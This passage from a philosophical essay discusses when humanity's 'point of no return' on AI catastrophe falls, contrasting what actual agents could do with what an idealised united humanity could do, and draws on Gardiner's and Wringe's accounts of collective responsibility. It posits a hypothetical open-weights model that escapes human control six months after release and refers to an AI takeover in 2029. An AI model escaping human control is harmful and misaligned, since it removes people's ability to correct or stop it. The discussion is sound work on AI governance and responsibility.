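Gardiner also answers complaints about timing by arguing that even if the convention came too late for climate change, it could still help with later problems. This reply works for dangers that leave people in control, including the early stages of a slow handover to AI, but not for a takeover in 2029. Gardiner does accept a two-track approach, in which the UN climate talks continue alongside the convention. Governments could likewise negotiate a narrow treaty now on the most dangerous AI training, and leave a slower and more representative body to settle who may make permanent decisions for humanity.

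### Two senses of "humanity could have stopped"

The date of a point of no return depends on the agent, because some agents can still avert a catastrophe after others no longer can. If no united humanity exists, "humanity could still have stopped" may mean that some actual set of people or organisations could have prevented the catastrophe with the powers and time they had. Or it may mean only that everyone on Earth could have prevented it by acting together, although nothing could have got them to do so.

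Before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it could have stopped the model from spreading. After the release, stopping it would have required everyone with a copy to delete it. That is physically possible, but nobody has authority over everyone who has a copy.

Kimi has not caused a catastrophe, but suppose it had been a system that would escape human control six months after its release unless people deleted every copy. The point of no return would have been 4 November 2026 for Moonshot and everyone else who actually existed, and 4 May 2027 for an imagined united humanity. Between those dates, humanity could have stopped the catastrophe only in the sense that people could have deleted every copy if they had all acted together.

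Some cases lie between the two, because unorganised people may still have time to organise. Two governments that have never agreed on AI might be able to negotiate a treaty in a year but not in a week. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that people who could have helped may properly feel a kind of collective regret if they could have formed an agent able to prevent the harm, even if no such agent existed. On this view, the lack of a world authority doesn't excuse people who had time to create one.

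It is less clear whether humanity itself would have failed in a duty. *Abilities and Obligations* (2023) argues that groups can have abilities without being agents, but that groups as large as humanity cannot have obligations unless they are agents. *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'* (2020) had already argued that one common argument for this conclusion fails because it overlooks what people can do together without forming a single agent.

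Gardiner's account of responsibility avoids much of this dispute. He holds that individuals are originally responsible for common dangers and delegate that responsibility to institutions. If the institutions fail or do not exist, the responsibility returns to individuals. He imagines terrorists wiping out San Francisco's security forces and every level of government failing to respond. Americans elsewhere would then have to help repair those institutions or build new ones, though few would need to patrol the streets themselves. Similarly, a voter cannot halt an AI training run but can support a treaty, and the head of an AI company can do much more.

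The two senses also matter for planning. In the example, a government that took May 2027 as its deadline would have been relying on an agent that didn't exist, and would have been six months late.
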